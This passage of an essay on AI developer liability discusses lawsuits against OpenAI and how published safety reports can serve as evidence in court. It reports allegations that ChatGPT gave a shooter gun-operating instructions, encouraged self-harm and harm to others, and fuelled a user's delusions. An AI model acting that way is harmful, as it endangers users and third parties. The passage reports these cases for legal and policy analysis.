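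Another group of suits, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which two people died, tests the argument about deliberate misuse. The accused gunman had used ChatGPT beforehand, and Florida alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT gave him instructions for operating his gun. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

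If courts accepted the last point, victims could not use product liability law, though they could still allege negligence. But in May 2025, another federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, where those claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended shooting claims in November 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

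The question a court has to answer can also depend on who was harmed. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to throw out a suit against OpenAI over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, although a separate suit over her death was already under way. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge's reasoning that whether ChatGPT encouraged self-harm is not necessarily the same issue as whether it encouraged harm to others. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for either death, but it suggests that a safety report should give separate results for self-harm and harm to others.

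### A safety report as evidence

A published report could help a developer show in court that it took care by looking for a danger, measuring it, comparing the result with a limit set beforehand and acting on what it found. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its exposure to liability. A report can also support the defence that a deployer received a clear warning and ignored it.

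The same report can show that the developer knew about the danger and sold the model anyway, as carmakers learned from the Ford Pinto. In 1981, in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Pinto that caught fire. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions, and the results hurt the company because it had not then made inexpensive changes to protect the tank.

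Lawyers are already using AI developers' publications in this way. Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to show that the company knew the danger. In the report, OpenAI conceded that unsafe requests could lead the model to give "advice on committing crimes". The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn. Both claims can be true, because a technical report can prove what a company knew without warning a teenager's parents.

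The Raine complaint uses OpenAI's own accuracy figure against it. It cites OpenAI documentation saying that the company's moderation tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, and alleges that the tool gave the last image Raine uploaded a risk score of zero. If the tool was as accurate as OpenAI said, the company had strong evidence of his distress from his earlier messages, and if it was not, the published figure was falsely reassuring. A report stating what content the tool was tested on and where it failed would have been harder to use against the company.

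Knowing about a general risk also differs from knowing about a particular person. A failure rate shows that some users will get dangerous help, but not which ones. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) describes a California suit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI's automated system closed her stalker's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and that an employee restored it the next day. She says she later reported him herself. If she proves this, OpenAI will find it much harder to say that it could not have known, whether or not it had published a safety report.

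Developers might respond by publishing less, but that would protect them only partly. Courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, and Florida's complaint draws on accounts from former employees and testimony from an earlier trial. Skipping the tests is also risky, since a company can be liable for dangers it should have discovered. However, a victim would then have to prove what a test would have found, which is harder than pointing to an actual result.

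Some legal exposure for developers benefits the public. In the earlier example, the fix costs $2 million. If the harm leads to a $30 million claim, and victims have a 5% chance of proving their case when the test results stay private, the developer's expected loss is $1.5 million, so it saves money by leaving the fault alone. If publication raises that chance to 50%, the expected loss is $15 million, and the developer saves money by fixing the fault. The same incentive makes it risky to require developers to publish their results without requiring them to run particular tests. The rule should include a duty to test, because a developer could otherwise keep its expected loss low by not looking for faults.

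Lawmakers could also reduce the legal risk of publishing bad results. Federal courts already refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof that the product was defective, so that companies are not afraid to fix things. A similar rule for AI could stop improvements made after a developer publishes a bad result from being used as proof of a defect, while still letting victims use the result itself as evidence. Federal law goes further for aviation and other transport accidents, keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of damages suits. That broader protection suits an independent investigator better than a company reporting on its own product, because victims of an AI system may have little other evidence.

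Kierans and colleagues suggest another incentive, modelled on the American law that limits liability for nuclear accidents. Developers whose safety practices passed certification would have their liability capped. This might persuade companies to accept more scrutiny, but victims would bear any loss above the cap unless the government paid it. The lack of agreed testing standards would also make certification difficult.
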